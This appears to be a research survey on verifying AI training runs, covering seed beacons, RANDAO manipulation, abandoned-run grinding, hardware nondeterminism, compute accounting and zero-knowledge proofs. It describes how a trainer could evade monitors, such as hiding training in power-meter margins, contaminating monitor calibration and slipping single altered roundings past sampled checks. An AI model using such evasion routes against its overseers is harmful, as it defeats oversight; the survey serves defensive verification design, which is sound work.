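The cryptocurrency Ethereum has a built-in beacon called RANDAO. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 12-second slots. For each slot, it randomly selects one participant who may propose a block, with probability proportional to the participant's stake, the money they have deposited. Each published block contains the proposer's signature of the epoch number, and RANDAO mixes the hash of that signature into its running random value. The proposer can't choose the signature's value but can withhold the block.

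Withholding a block is useful at the end of an epoch, when no honest participant will change the value again. Someone who controls the last k slots can compute 2^k possible results and pick one, so controlling two slots gives four choices. They lose the reward for each block they withhold.

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) computed the best withholding strategy for a participant who wants to propose as many blocks as possible. A participant with 5% of the stake gets 5.048% of the slots, and one with 20% gets 20.68%. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues showed in *Forking the RANDAO* (2025) that a large participant can also push other people's blocks off the chain, which raises the share for a 20% stake to 20.96%.

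These gains concern slots, but the same arithmetic applies to seeds. A participant with a share α of the stake controls exactly the last k slots of a random epoch with probability α^k(1 − α). The average number of values it can choose from is therefore

(1 − α)/(1 − 2α), for α below one half.

This comes to 1.5 for a quarter of the stake. The table compares the chance of getting a desired outcome with different seed sources. It counts only withheld blocks and assumes that the attacker can judge each seed in time.

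| Source of the seed | An outcome that half of all seeds give | An outcome that 1 seed in 1,000 gives |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased beacon | 50% | 0.1% |
| Next Bitcoin block, attacker with a quarter of mining power | 57.1% | 0.13% |
| RANDAO, attacker with a quarter of the stake | 57.5% | 0.15% |
| Trainer trying 1,000 seeds in private | practically 100% | 63% |

The RANDAO figures hold only if the trainer names the epoch before anyone knows who will propose its blocks. Ethereum determines the proposers about 13 minutes before the epoch ends. A trainer with enough stake could otherwise wait for an epoch in which it holds many of the last slots and name that one. Nagy and colleagues found eight such epochs in two years of records up to October 2024. In each, Lido, the largest staking organisation, held the last eight slots and could have chosen among 256 values.

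Lido had 47,694 opportunities to manipulate RANDAO in that period. In 12,883 cases it published all its final blocks even though withholding at least one would have earned it more slots. Nagy and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of manipulation by any large participant. This is good evidence about people who wanted more slots, but a trainer who stands to gain from a particular seed would have a different motive.

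### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function removes the advantage of going last. Computing it takes a set number of steps in sequence, so extra processors do not speed it up, but checking the result is quick. In Unicorn, a design Lenstra and Wesolowski proposed in 2015, anyone can take part by publishing a random number within a fixed period. Someone then hashes all the numbers together and runs the result through the delay function. If the delay is longer than the period, nobody can learn how their own number affects the output before the deadline.

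Choi, Manoj and Bonneau explain that this works even if only one participant is honest, because that participant's number forces everyone to start the slow computation again. A regulator, a rival company and a consumer group could each contribute a number, and anyone who trusts at least one of them can trust the seed.

A delay also strengthens a Bitcoin beacon. If computing the seed from a block takes an hour, a miner who finds a block must either publish it before knowing the seed or risk losing it. If that miner has a quarter of the mining power, the other miners have about a 99% chance of finding a block within the hour.

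A delay function cannot fully replace the beacon. If the seed were the delayed hash of the trainer's commitment, the trainer could compute this hash for many commitments in parallel. With a one-hour delay and a thousand processors, it could test 168,000 seeds in a week. That is still too many, though far fewer than the billions it could test with an ordinary hash.

a16z crypto's *public randomness and randomness beacons* reports that the Chia blockchain already uses a delay function and that the company StarkWare has built a trial beacon with one. It also describes plans for Ethereum to adopt delay functions using special hardware, but Nagy and colleagues found that Ethereum still used plain RANDAO in early 2025 and described delay functions as hard to deploy.

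### Seeds from the verifier

If only one verifier needs convincing, that verifier can replace the beacon. The trainer sends its commitment, the verifier replies with a random number, and training begins. Tan and colleagues consider even this a complication, because the two parties must interact before training.

A verifier who knows the data could try to choose a number that harms the trainer, for example by making the model fail a test. To prevent this, the verifier can commit to its number before receiving the trainer's commitment and reveal it afterwards, so that neither party can adapt its choice to the other's.

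Tan and colleagues mainly object that if there were many verifiers, each would want its own number, and training again for each would be prohibitively expensive. At the earlier price of $450,000 per run, training for a hundred verifiers would cost $45 million. It would also produce a hundred different models, and the trainer would probably release only one.

The verifiers can avoid this by producing one number together. Each publishes a commitment to a random number, and once all the commitments are public, they all reveal their numbers. The sum, or a hash of all the numbers, becomes the shared value b. One training run is then enough for all the verifiers, and each knows that its own honest contribution made b unpredictable to the trainer.

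As in RANDAO, the last person to reveal can see the result first and withhold their number if they dislike it. If the rule leaves out missing numbers, ten participants who collude with the trainer and reveal last can choose among 1,024 results. If the rule cancels the draw, they can force a new one, though everyone sees who refused. A delay function solves the problem here too, as does a *timed commitment*, which others can open by a slow computation if its owner refuses.

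The joint draw therefore resolves the cost objection for verifiers who take part. A customer who wants to check the model two years later did not take part, so they have to trust that at least one participant was honest. Users of a shared beacon like drand have to trust the same thing, since its output is also a joint draw, made by people who may never have heard of the trainer.

Tan and colleagues object to beacons as well, because they add an outside dependency, more trust and new constraints on training. The dependency is fairly small because the trainer needs only one value, and a verifier can reduce the required trust by combining sources of randomness. The constraints are more serious, because a company that usually adjusts its data or settings during a long run would have to decide on them, or on a rule for changing them, before it learns the seed.

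### Seeds from the previous block

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, use a blockchain's own blocks as the source of seeds. In their system, miners train models instead of solving hash puzzles, and earn the block reward for doing so. Each miner's seed is

φ = Hash(previous block, miner's identity).

The seed determines how each pass divides the examples into minibatches. The miner publishes a hash of the weights at regular intervals, and the verifier picks some of the intervals at random, retrains them and checks that the weights match. Zhao and colleagues estimate that checking takes no more than a tenth of the work of training, while zero-knowledge proofs take at least a thousand times the work of training.

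Because the seed depends on the previous block, miners can't earn the reward by submitting a task they have already solved. Their old run used a different seed, so they must train again. The seed also depends on the miner's identity, which makes each miner's run different and helps prove who trained a stolen model. Fixing the seed also lets the verifier require an almost exact match between the original run and the repeated one. An earlier scheme by Jia and colleagues accepted small differences between the two, and attackers had used that tolerance to pass off forged records.

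This design gives less protection against a trainer who wants a particular model. The task description specifies the starting weights, so whoever writes the task can deliberately build structure into them. The formula does not include the data, so the system must also ensure that the dataset was fixed before the previous block appeared. A trainer also gets a separate seed for each identity they hold, and so can choose among many seeds unless identities are limited or expensive.

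Zhao and colleagues designed the system for miners who cheat to save computing power. A trainer who grinds instead uses more computing power, doing extra runs to get a model they prefer, although the block reward stays the same. Penalties for skipped work do not deter them, because every run they submit is genuine.

### Public seeds in decentralised training

Several recent projects train language models on computers owned by many strangers and use public seeds to assign the data. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model this way in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. In each round, a seed, the participant's identity and the round number determine which data the participant trains on. The participant then submits a proposed weight update.

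The seed assigns data to participants so that a validator can catch those who copy someone else's update. The validator measures how much an update improves the model's predictions on the assigned data and on other, randomly selected data. An honest update should usually help more with the assigned data, so the validator raises a running score when it does and lowers the score when it doesn't. Participants may also train on data they choose, so the seed determines only part of what goes into an update. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports using the same check for a 72-billion-parameter model.

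Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, apply a public seed to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by writing answers and receiving scores for them. Outside contributors' computers generated the answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, while trusted central machines updated the weights. To stop contributors from picking easy questions, the system selects each contributor's questions with

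seed = address × step + number of submissions in that step.

Validators repeat the selection and reject answers to any other questions. But because every input to the formula is predictable, someone who can create several addresses can work out beforehand which questions each will receive, and register the address with the most convenient ones. Hashing the address and step together with a beacon value published after registration would prevent this.

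The formula also doesn't control how the answers are generated. A language model picks each word partly by chance, and the validators check whether the probabilities of the chosen words look normal, so a contributor might generate several answers to the same question and submit the one it prefers.

*Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) comes closer to committing first and drawing afterwards. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and share only the results. Here, they first publish hashes of their reports. A verifiable random function, which produces a random value and a proof that it is correct, then supplies the seed that pairs participants. Another value from the same function selects the samples on which the system compares them.

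## What stops a trainer from abandoning runs it dislikes?

A trainer that commits to its data and settings before a beacon publishes its value cannot choose the resulting seed, but it can register k commitments, each with a different salt, and get k independent seeds. It can then prove one run and never mention the others, even though the beacon worked correctly and the proof is valid.

Suppose the trainer wants an outcome that 5% of seeds produce, and registers 20 commitments. The chance that at least one seed produces it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, the same as for 20 private attempts. If the outcome depends only on the data order, the trainer can compute the order from each seed and train only once, with the best seed. Commitments hide their content, so outsiders cannot tell whether 20 commitments stand for 20 unrelated projects or for one dataset with 20 salts.

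### Registers, identities and deposits

With a public register of all commitments, the verifier would at least know how large k is. This helps against rare outcomes, since a one-in-a-million outcome has at most a one in 50,000 chance of occurring in 20 commitments, but it does not help against the 5% outcome.

In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposed a ledger that would record a whole training run rather than only its start. The trainer first publishes a hash of the dataset, starting weights and architecture, then publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Separate devices record the traffic between the trainer's machines. An abandoned run would leave a chain of hashes that stops early. The researchers expect the system to add about 2–10% to the cost of training, but a working prototype is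 about three years away.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a signed record of training to which the trainer can only add entries. They tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters, where it made training at most 1.19 times slower. They also run a public leaderboard of certified runs. But each record covers only one run, and a leaderboard gives trainers a reason to record several runs and submit the best.

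Allowing one commitment per identity would reduce k to 1 if every trainer had only one identity. But a company can get more identities by setting up subsidiaries or asking a partner to register for it. The limit would also hinder an honest company that trains many models.

A deposit that the trainer loses if it abandons a run makes each extra attempt more expensive. Suppose an outcome with a 5% chance of occurring is worth $10 million to the trainer. After an unwelcome result, another attempt is worth $500,000 on average, so the lost deposit and the cost of training must together exceed that amount to deter it. The verifier usually doesn't know what an outcome is worth to the trainer, and an honest trainer whose run fails loses the same deposit. A trainer with enough money can also finish and prove 20 runs, get every deposit back, and release only the model it prefers.

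The blockchain system of Zhao and colleagues has optional deposits, about as large as the block reward, that allow the verifier to check less of the training. A miner loses the deposit only for faking work, so one who discards a genuine run keeps it.

If the trainer had to report every run, the verifier could see whether the released model was typical of them. Some developers already publish a great deal. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open language models, and the team released the logs of 58 training runs along with counts of the problems on branches it discarded. But a voluntary report can't prove that it includes every run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) encourages companies to publish hashed records of their large runs, but points out that this would not prove they had trained no other models.

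### Accounting for the chips

Shavit's main proposal is to look for undisclosed runs on the chips themselves. It has four steps.

1. At random moments, built-in software on each AI chip briefly stops the work, copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and stores a hash of the copy.
2. The trainer keeps a record of every run, including the data, the settings, the seed and regular checkpoints.
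3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, using a directory of who owns each one.
4. For every stored hash they find, the trainer must supply the record of the run that produced those weights. The inspectors check the record by retraining parts of the run on computers that both sides trust.

A discarded run leaves the same traces as a successful one, so the trainer would have to explain it too. Shavit also suggests requiring that the starting weights come from a known generator and a short seed. Otherwise, a trainer could present one long run as several short ones, using the final weights of each as the starting weights of the next.

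Whether a run leaves a trace depends on its size. The figures below use Shavit's example, in which each chip stores a hash once every ten days on average. The estimate for K2-Horizon assumes six operations per active weight per token, a common rule of thumb.

| Run | Days of work for one H100 chip | Expected number of hashes | Chance of leaving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 364 | practically 0% |
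| Fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model | about 540 | 54 | practically 0% |
| Eight chips for a day | 8 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Eight chips for an hour | 0.33 | 0.03 | 97% |

A trainer could repeat the one-hour run 20 times and still have a 51% chance of leaving no hash. Even when hashes exist, inspectors have to find them. Shavit calculates that if a company owns 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of GPT-3's size within a month. Catching a run 30 times larger would take about 770. Shavit states that the system does not cover small-scale training and that nobody has a provably secure way to check the records.

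Another approach is compute accounting, in which the verifier tries to show that a data centre had no capacity left for undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. The verifier can count the hours the chips were active and assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. It can estimate the number of operations from the power the chips used. Or it can check that the pattern of power use matches the declared work.

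All three leave a margin of error. Baker and colleagues note that chips can use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their capacity. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations that actually used 1.5 × 10^25. If the verifier has to tolerate an unexplained 50%, a trainer can hide fine-tuning in it. The largest K2-Horizon model used 15.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in pretraining and 330 billion in supervised fine-tuning, or about 2% as many. If each token takes the same amount of compute, the unexplained 50% would be enough to repeat that fine-tuning about 23 times.

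Power readings leave a wide margin for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to exclude. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. Even that is enough compute for more than two fine-tunings of K2-Horizon's size for each pretraining run the machine could complete.

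Power readings are better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one chip whose declared work was answering queries or standing idle. A monitor calibrated only on the declared work detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. But an operator could evade the monitor by secretly training while the verifier recorded the calibration samples. Adding 18 short samples of training to 340 samples of declared work completely hid one kind of disguised training.

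A company that trains models would also declare training. A second run with the same program and a different seed should draw almost the same current as the first, so this kind of monitor would be unlikely to flag it. The verifier would have to compare the total training time with the declared runs, and that check again depends on the margins of compute accounting.

### Why honest trainers restart

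The strictest rule would allow one commitment, one seed and one uninterrupted run, but large training runs cannot meet it. *GoCkpt* (2025) reports that the training of Meta's Llama 3 was interrupted every three hours on average over 54 days, or more than 400 times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes restarting the whole job from the last checkpoint whenever a machine that updates the weights fails.

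Restarts after hardware failures need not give the trainer any choice. If the run resumes from the saved weights with the minibatches that the seed determines, and the arithmetic repeats exactly, the result is the same as it would have been without the failure.

Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's errors, are harder to handle because engineers often respond by changing the run. *COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 spikes in the training of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, the engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the minibatches that had set off the spike. During the training of Meta's OPT, engineers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, and restarted. In both cases, the trainer changed the run after seeing how it was going, which a fixed seed is meant to prevent. A dishonest trainer could use a spike as an excuse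 to drop minibatches it dislikes.

K2-Horizon provides the most detailed recent record of abandoned training. While pretraining its largest, 375-billion-parameter model, the team returned to a checkpoint older than the latest one 40 times, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The longest discarded 4,217 steps. In the first of two phases, 69% of all spikes occurred on branches that the team later abandoned. At one point, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and got past the problem only after an engineer went back another 500 steps.

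A verifier might accept rollbacks that follow a rule fixed in advance. The K2 team had such a rule for part of the process. Its monitor restarted the run if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. But the team notes that these thresholds need adjusting if the usual loss changes, and it deliberately left repeated failures to an engineer's judgement.

Trainers also need trial runs to find good settings. To choose a batch size for the 375-billion-parameter model, the K2 team compared two sizes on three small models and tried nine learning rates for each combination, for 54 runs in total. These trials don't help a trainer find a lucky seed for the large model, but they would still fill a public register with abandoned runs, which the verifier would have to distinguish from attempts to get a better seed.

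### What registration achieved in medicine

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. A company that runs several trials of a drug and publishes only the successful ones can make a useless drug look effective. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's list of 74 trials. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the remaining 36 trials, 22 never appeared in journals, and 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because companies had to register them with the regulator beforehand.

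Public registration of clinical trials became common after 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large, publicly funded trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration is a plausible reason, since researchers could no longer choose the main outcome after seeing the data, but other changes in medicine may have contributed.

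Registering a clinical trial does not ensure that anyone reports its results. US law requires many trials to publish their results in a public register within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had reported at all. The regulator could have fined the others but had not.

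Training runs are easier to hide than drug trials. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and usually the approval of an ethics committee, so many outsiders know about it. A training run may be known only to the trainer's staff. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programmes and interviews among their methods. They note that large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, but say the value of these methods depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

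### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The cost of the largest pretraining runs already discourages trainers from secretly repeating them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like the largest Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. Twenty such runs would cost $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. At 54 days each, they would take about three years if run one after another, or need about 330,000 chips if run at once.

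Repeats on that scale are also hard to hide. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the power use of a data centre that was supposed to be answering queries. Their method detected at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of readings. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of the disguised runs were still detectable over a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model.

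A trainer could more easily repeat only the end of a pretraining run. The K2 team once went back 4,217 steps, which is less than 1% of the run's 450,000. Repeating that many steps twenty times would take about a fifth of the computation of a full run. A fixed seed makes these attempts pointless if they must all use the same minibatches and settings, but not if the trainer may skip minibatches or adjust the learning rate.

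Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat and is harder to detect. Shavit's system does not cover fine-tuning, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The data-centre simulation treats several fine-tuning runs as normal background activity. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* chains together the proofs of all the updates in a run using hashes of the model's state, but a trainer could start many chains and submit only one.

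A verifier of a fine-tuned model must assume that the trainer made as many attempts as it could, so the verifier can rule out only very rare outcomes.

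## Does a fixed seed fix the trained model?

A beacon value limits the trainer to one model per commitment only if the data and the seed determine the weights. They do in exact arithmetic, but the chips that train neural networks round after almost every operation, and the rounded results depend on details the seed does not control.

### Why the same seed can give different weights

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and again rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

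Srivastava, Arora and Boneh give an example in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in this order with 32-bit precision and then rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Swapping the last two numbers gives 23.375. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between these two 16-bit numbers, so a tiny error in the 32-bit sum determines which one it rounds to.

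A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. GPUs with different numbers of cores divide the work differently, and memory delays can change the order in which threads finish. Training software has settings that force a fixed order on one type of GPU. With these settings, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights each time they repeated a run on the same type of GPU, but they got three different models when they ran the same program with the same seed on three types of Nvidia GPU.

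A seed may not even fix the random numbers. PyTorch, a widely used training library, generates long lists of random numbers in parallel. Srivastava and colleagues tested five types of GPU and found that one seed gave the same numbers on all of them only for lists of up to 40,960. At 40,961 numbers, one of the older GPUs gave different values, and at 69,633 a second GPU did too. They avoided the mismatch by generating long lists in blocks of at most 40,960.

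### How far a rounding difference grows

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested how small a change can lead to a different model. The researchers repeated a training run with every source of randomness fixed, changing only one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The resulting models varied about as much as when the researchers changed any other source of randomness. They calculated that training magnified the initial change 18 million times as measured by the loss and 260 million times as measured by accuracy.

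Srivastava and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They compared ten pairs of models that differed only in the type of GPU with ten pairs that differed in the data order. The average distance between the weights was 1.1 for different GPUs and 133.2 for different orders. The average distance between the outputs was 0.26 for different GPUs and 5.3 for different orders.

These results need not conflict. Rounding differences take time to grow, and Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different GPUs kept diverging throughout training. They do not state how long the runs in the comparison lasted. The two papers also measured different things, and a small shift in a model's outputs can flip a borderline prediction. A verifier should therefore assume that rounding can change individual predictions, and that in a long training run it may matter as much as the seed.

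### Grinding without changing the seed

A trainer with a fixed seed can still grind if the type of GPU or the way the sums are divided changes the trained model. It can train under many such variations and keep the model it prefers. If the resulting models differ as much as models from different seeds do, trying a thousand variations gives the trainer the same advantage as trying a thousand seeds, even if the fixed seed came from a perfect beacon.

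This is an inference from the instability result, but Srivastava and colleagues describe a closely related attack on their own scheme. In that scheme, an auditor repeats the whole training run and must get exactly the same weights. The trainer and auditor both compute each layer's output with 64-bit precision and then round it to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. A difference remains only when a value is so close to halfway between two 32-bit values that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded each value near a halfway point, and the auditor rounds the same way.

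The scheme worked for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for GPT-2, which has 117 million. The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed record was 96 megabytes per update for ResNet-50, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes over CIFAR-10. The auditor needed fewer than one in ten million of the recorded directions.

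A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the n roundings for which the auditor would accept either direction, and choose among up to 2^n models. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk limited because n is small. The auditor had to correct only about 25 values per update for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. But the full ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 updates, which makes n roughly two million. No trainer could try every combination, but ten such roundings are enough to give 1,024 models, each requiring one training run.

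Srivastava and colleagues also point out that the trainer cannot use this method to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every available model comes from the correct data and settings. A trainer who grinds seeds is limited in the same way, but can still change a borderline decision.

Their pseudocode for the auditor lacks a check that would keep n this low. The auditor reverses a rounding whenever the record calls for it, even if its own value is far from the halfway point. An auditor who followed the pseudocode literally would let the trainer choose the direction of almost every rounding in the run. The auditor should reject any entry that calls for a reversal when its own value is far from the halfway point.

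Coarser rounding could make the record unnecessary. When Srivastava and colleagues also cleared the last five bits of each 32-bit result, the auditor did not need to correct anything in either model. Accuracy did not change, though training took longer. A verifier could then refuse all records, leaving the trainer nothing to choose. In a longer run, however, an honest trainer might occasionally fail the check.

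### Accepting results within a tolerance

The alternative to exact checking is to accept small differences. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples went into each minibatch. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts it if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The trainer can use ordinary software, and an honest record passes even if the verifier has different hardware.

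The tolerance also gives the trainer some choice over the weights. Suppose the verifier accepts any weights within a distance δ of its own result. At each checkpoint, the trainer can then replace the computed weights with others up to δ away. If the trainer always shifts the weights in the same direction and later training does not undo the changes, K checkpoints can move them by up to Kδ. Unintentional errors of size δ in random directions would add up to only about √K·δ. For 1,000 checkpoints, the two totals are 1,000δ and about 32δ. A trainer who only wants another attempt at grinding needs just one such change, because further training magnifies it.

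Jia and colleagues designed their scheme to settle who owns a model, so they count a forgery as cheating only if it takes less computation than honest training. This definition excludes grinding. The scheme also lets the trainer supply the sequence of minibatches.

Exact checking is simpler for the verifier, who can compare two 32-byte hashes. Hashes can't show whether two sets of weights are close, so a scheme with a tolerance has to store the weights themselves. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per update, more than 140 times the size of their record of roundings.

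### Fixing the order of every addition

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) prevents the differences with a software library called RepOps. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the product is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each sum in the same order, so the trainer doesn't need to record roundings and can't choose them.

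The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the GPU. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer than with standard software on an A100, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, took 312% longer on the A100. Arun and colleagues explain that small matrices leave much of the GPU idle when it has to add in a fixed order.

RepOps so far works only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, while developers train large models on thousands of chips, mostly in 16-bit formats. Arun and colleagues still prefer it to recording roundings, partly because recording assumes that differences between GPUs always stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

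### Exact arithmetic inside proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem by calculating with whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order. Systems such as zkDL therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, which might represent 1.25 as 1,250 thousandths. If the rounding rule is also fixed, the data and the seed determine the model exactly. Garg and colleagues' protocol lacks this property because the trainer supplies the masks that determine how values are rounded.

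Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof covers a different computation from the one a GPU normally performs. The trainer must either also train in fixed-point arithmetic or prove something about a model it did not train.

These proofs are also slow to generate. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML, an early system that checks only a random sample of updates, took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that took 1.5 seconds, for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Kaizen needs 22 minutes to prove one update on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights.

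Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proofs that cover the GPU's actual arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format common in large models. The proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses whole-number arithmetic to check that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly in an order declared beforehand. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 elementary equations. Checking every such operation in one update of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations, so the verifier checks only 4,605 random entries of most matrix products. This reduces the total to 2.6 × 10^13 equations, which the researchers estimate would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours.

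The proof times are estimates, but the researchers measured how much making training exactly repeatable slows it down. On eight H100 chips, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained 1.6% more slowly on texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% more slowly on texts of 8,192. Dividing individual layers among several chips, as developers often do with larger models, would slow training further, because the repeatable settings for combining the chips' partial results reduced communication speed by at least 64%.

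| Method | Cost | What the trainer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (Jia and colleagues) | Storing the weights at each checkpoint | Any weights within the tolerance |
| Recorded roundings (Srivastava and colleagues) | 20–40% more time for the trainer; 20–96 MB per update | Roundings near a halfway point |
| Fixed order of additions (Arun and colleagues) | 67–374% more time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama | Nothing, on a single GPU |
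| Fixed-point proofs | 11 times the computation for VeriML; far more for larger networks | Nothing, if the rounding rule is fixed and the proof covers every update |
| Proofs in BF16 (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 1.6–8.2% more training time; proofs estimated at 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Rare deviations that the samples miss |

### Why samples miss a single changed rounding

Random sampling reliably catches large-scale cheating. With 4,605 samples, the probability of missing errors that affect 1% of a matrix is about 10^−20. But a trainer who wants to grind may need only one wrong rounding in the run.

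The trainer could change one entry of a matrix with 34 million entries, during one of 100,000 updates, and compute everything afterwards correctly. A verifier that samples 1,000 updates and 4,605 entries of this matrix in each has about a 1.4 in a million chance of catching the change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably miss a single bad update, but do not discuss grinding. If the instability result holds for large models, the trainer could use such changes to get as many different models from one seed as it has the compute to train.

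If the verifier finds a wrong number, whoever trained the model could blame a hardware fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that a chip silently corrupts a result once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of work. At that rate, a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. The researchers leave open how a verifier could tell these errors from deliberate changes.

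*Training Witnesses*, the September 2026 system that keeps a signed record of a run, has the same limitation. Liu and Sharma include the random seeds in the recorded state or data of each update, so that a checking program can repeat the update exactly. In their tests, the program repeated about 1% of updates. If a repeat always exposed a false update, a trainer who falsified 500 updates would escape detection about 0.7% of the time, but one who falsified a single update would escape 99% of the time. The real chances can be higher, because the program does not compare every weight.

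Liu and Sharma also allow for numerical differences between machines. The record contains a compressed fingerprint of the weights, and their tests count a change as detected only if it shifts the fingerprint by more than about one part in 100,000. The smallest possible change to a 32-bit weight is much smaller, at most one part in 8 million. Their security proof assumes exact arithmetic. They found that changes too small to detect hardly affect a model's outputs, but they tested this on a checkpoint without continuing the training, so the result doesn't cover small changes made early in the run, which have time to grow.

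The protocol gives each run a nonce, a random number used only once, and its formal rules treat an abandoned run as a failure. This stops the trainer from repeating a run until the random checks happen to miss its false updates. But the nonce does not determine the training seeds, which the trainer can still choose.

### What a specification has to fix besides the seed

If a detail affects the weights and the rules leave it open, the trainer can use it to get another model from the same seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues publish a template for a complete specification. Together with the experiments above, it shows how much the trainer has to commit to before the beacon publishes its value:

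- **The generator.** This includes the length of the blocks in which it produces numbers, and a rule for deriving separate random numbers for each update and each component, such as dropout.
- **The conversion to bell-curve values.** Generators produce evenly distributed numbers, while starting weights often follow a bell curve. The Box–Muller method turns the pair 0.5 and 0.5 into −1.18 and 0, while another standard method, the inverse distribution function, turns it into 0 and 0. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list exact rules for this step among the parts their proposal still lacks.
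- **The shuffling algorithm.** One program may fill the last place first and another the first place first, so the same random numbers give different orders.
- **The number formats.** The specification has to state the precision of every operation, the rounding rule, and when the program converts between formats.
- **The parallel layout.** Dividing the work among 512 chips instead of 1,024 changes the order in which partial sums come together.
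- **The software and hardware.** The template names the type of chip, the method for multiplying matrices and the version of the attention software.

Leaving even a few details open gives the trainer many possible runs to choose from. If the rules allow two generators, two conversion methods, two shuffling algorithms, four layouts and five software versions, there are 160 combinations. If each gives an independent result, a trainer who tries them all has about an 80% chance of getting an outcome that only one run in a hundred produces.

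Under a specification this strict, a verifier repeating part of a run five years later would also need the same type of chip as the trainer, or a slow program that imitates it exactly. An honest trainer who loses some chips during a run may have to continue with a different layout. The specification would need a rule for this, such as one permitted layout for each number of working chips, and the verifier would need evidence that the chips failed.

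## Can the random numbers stay secret without being chosen by the trainer?

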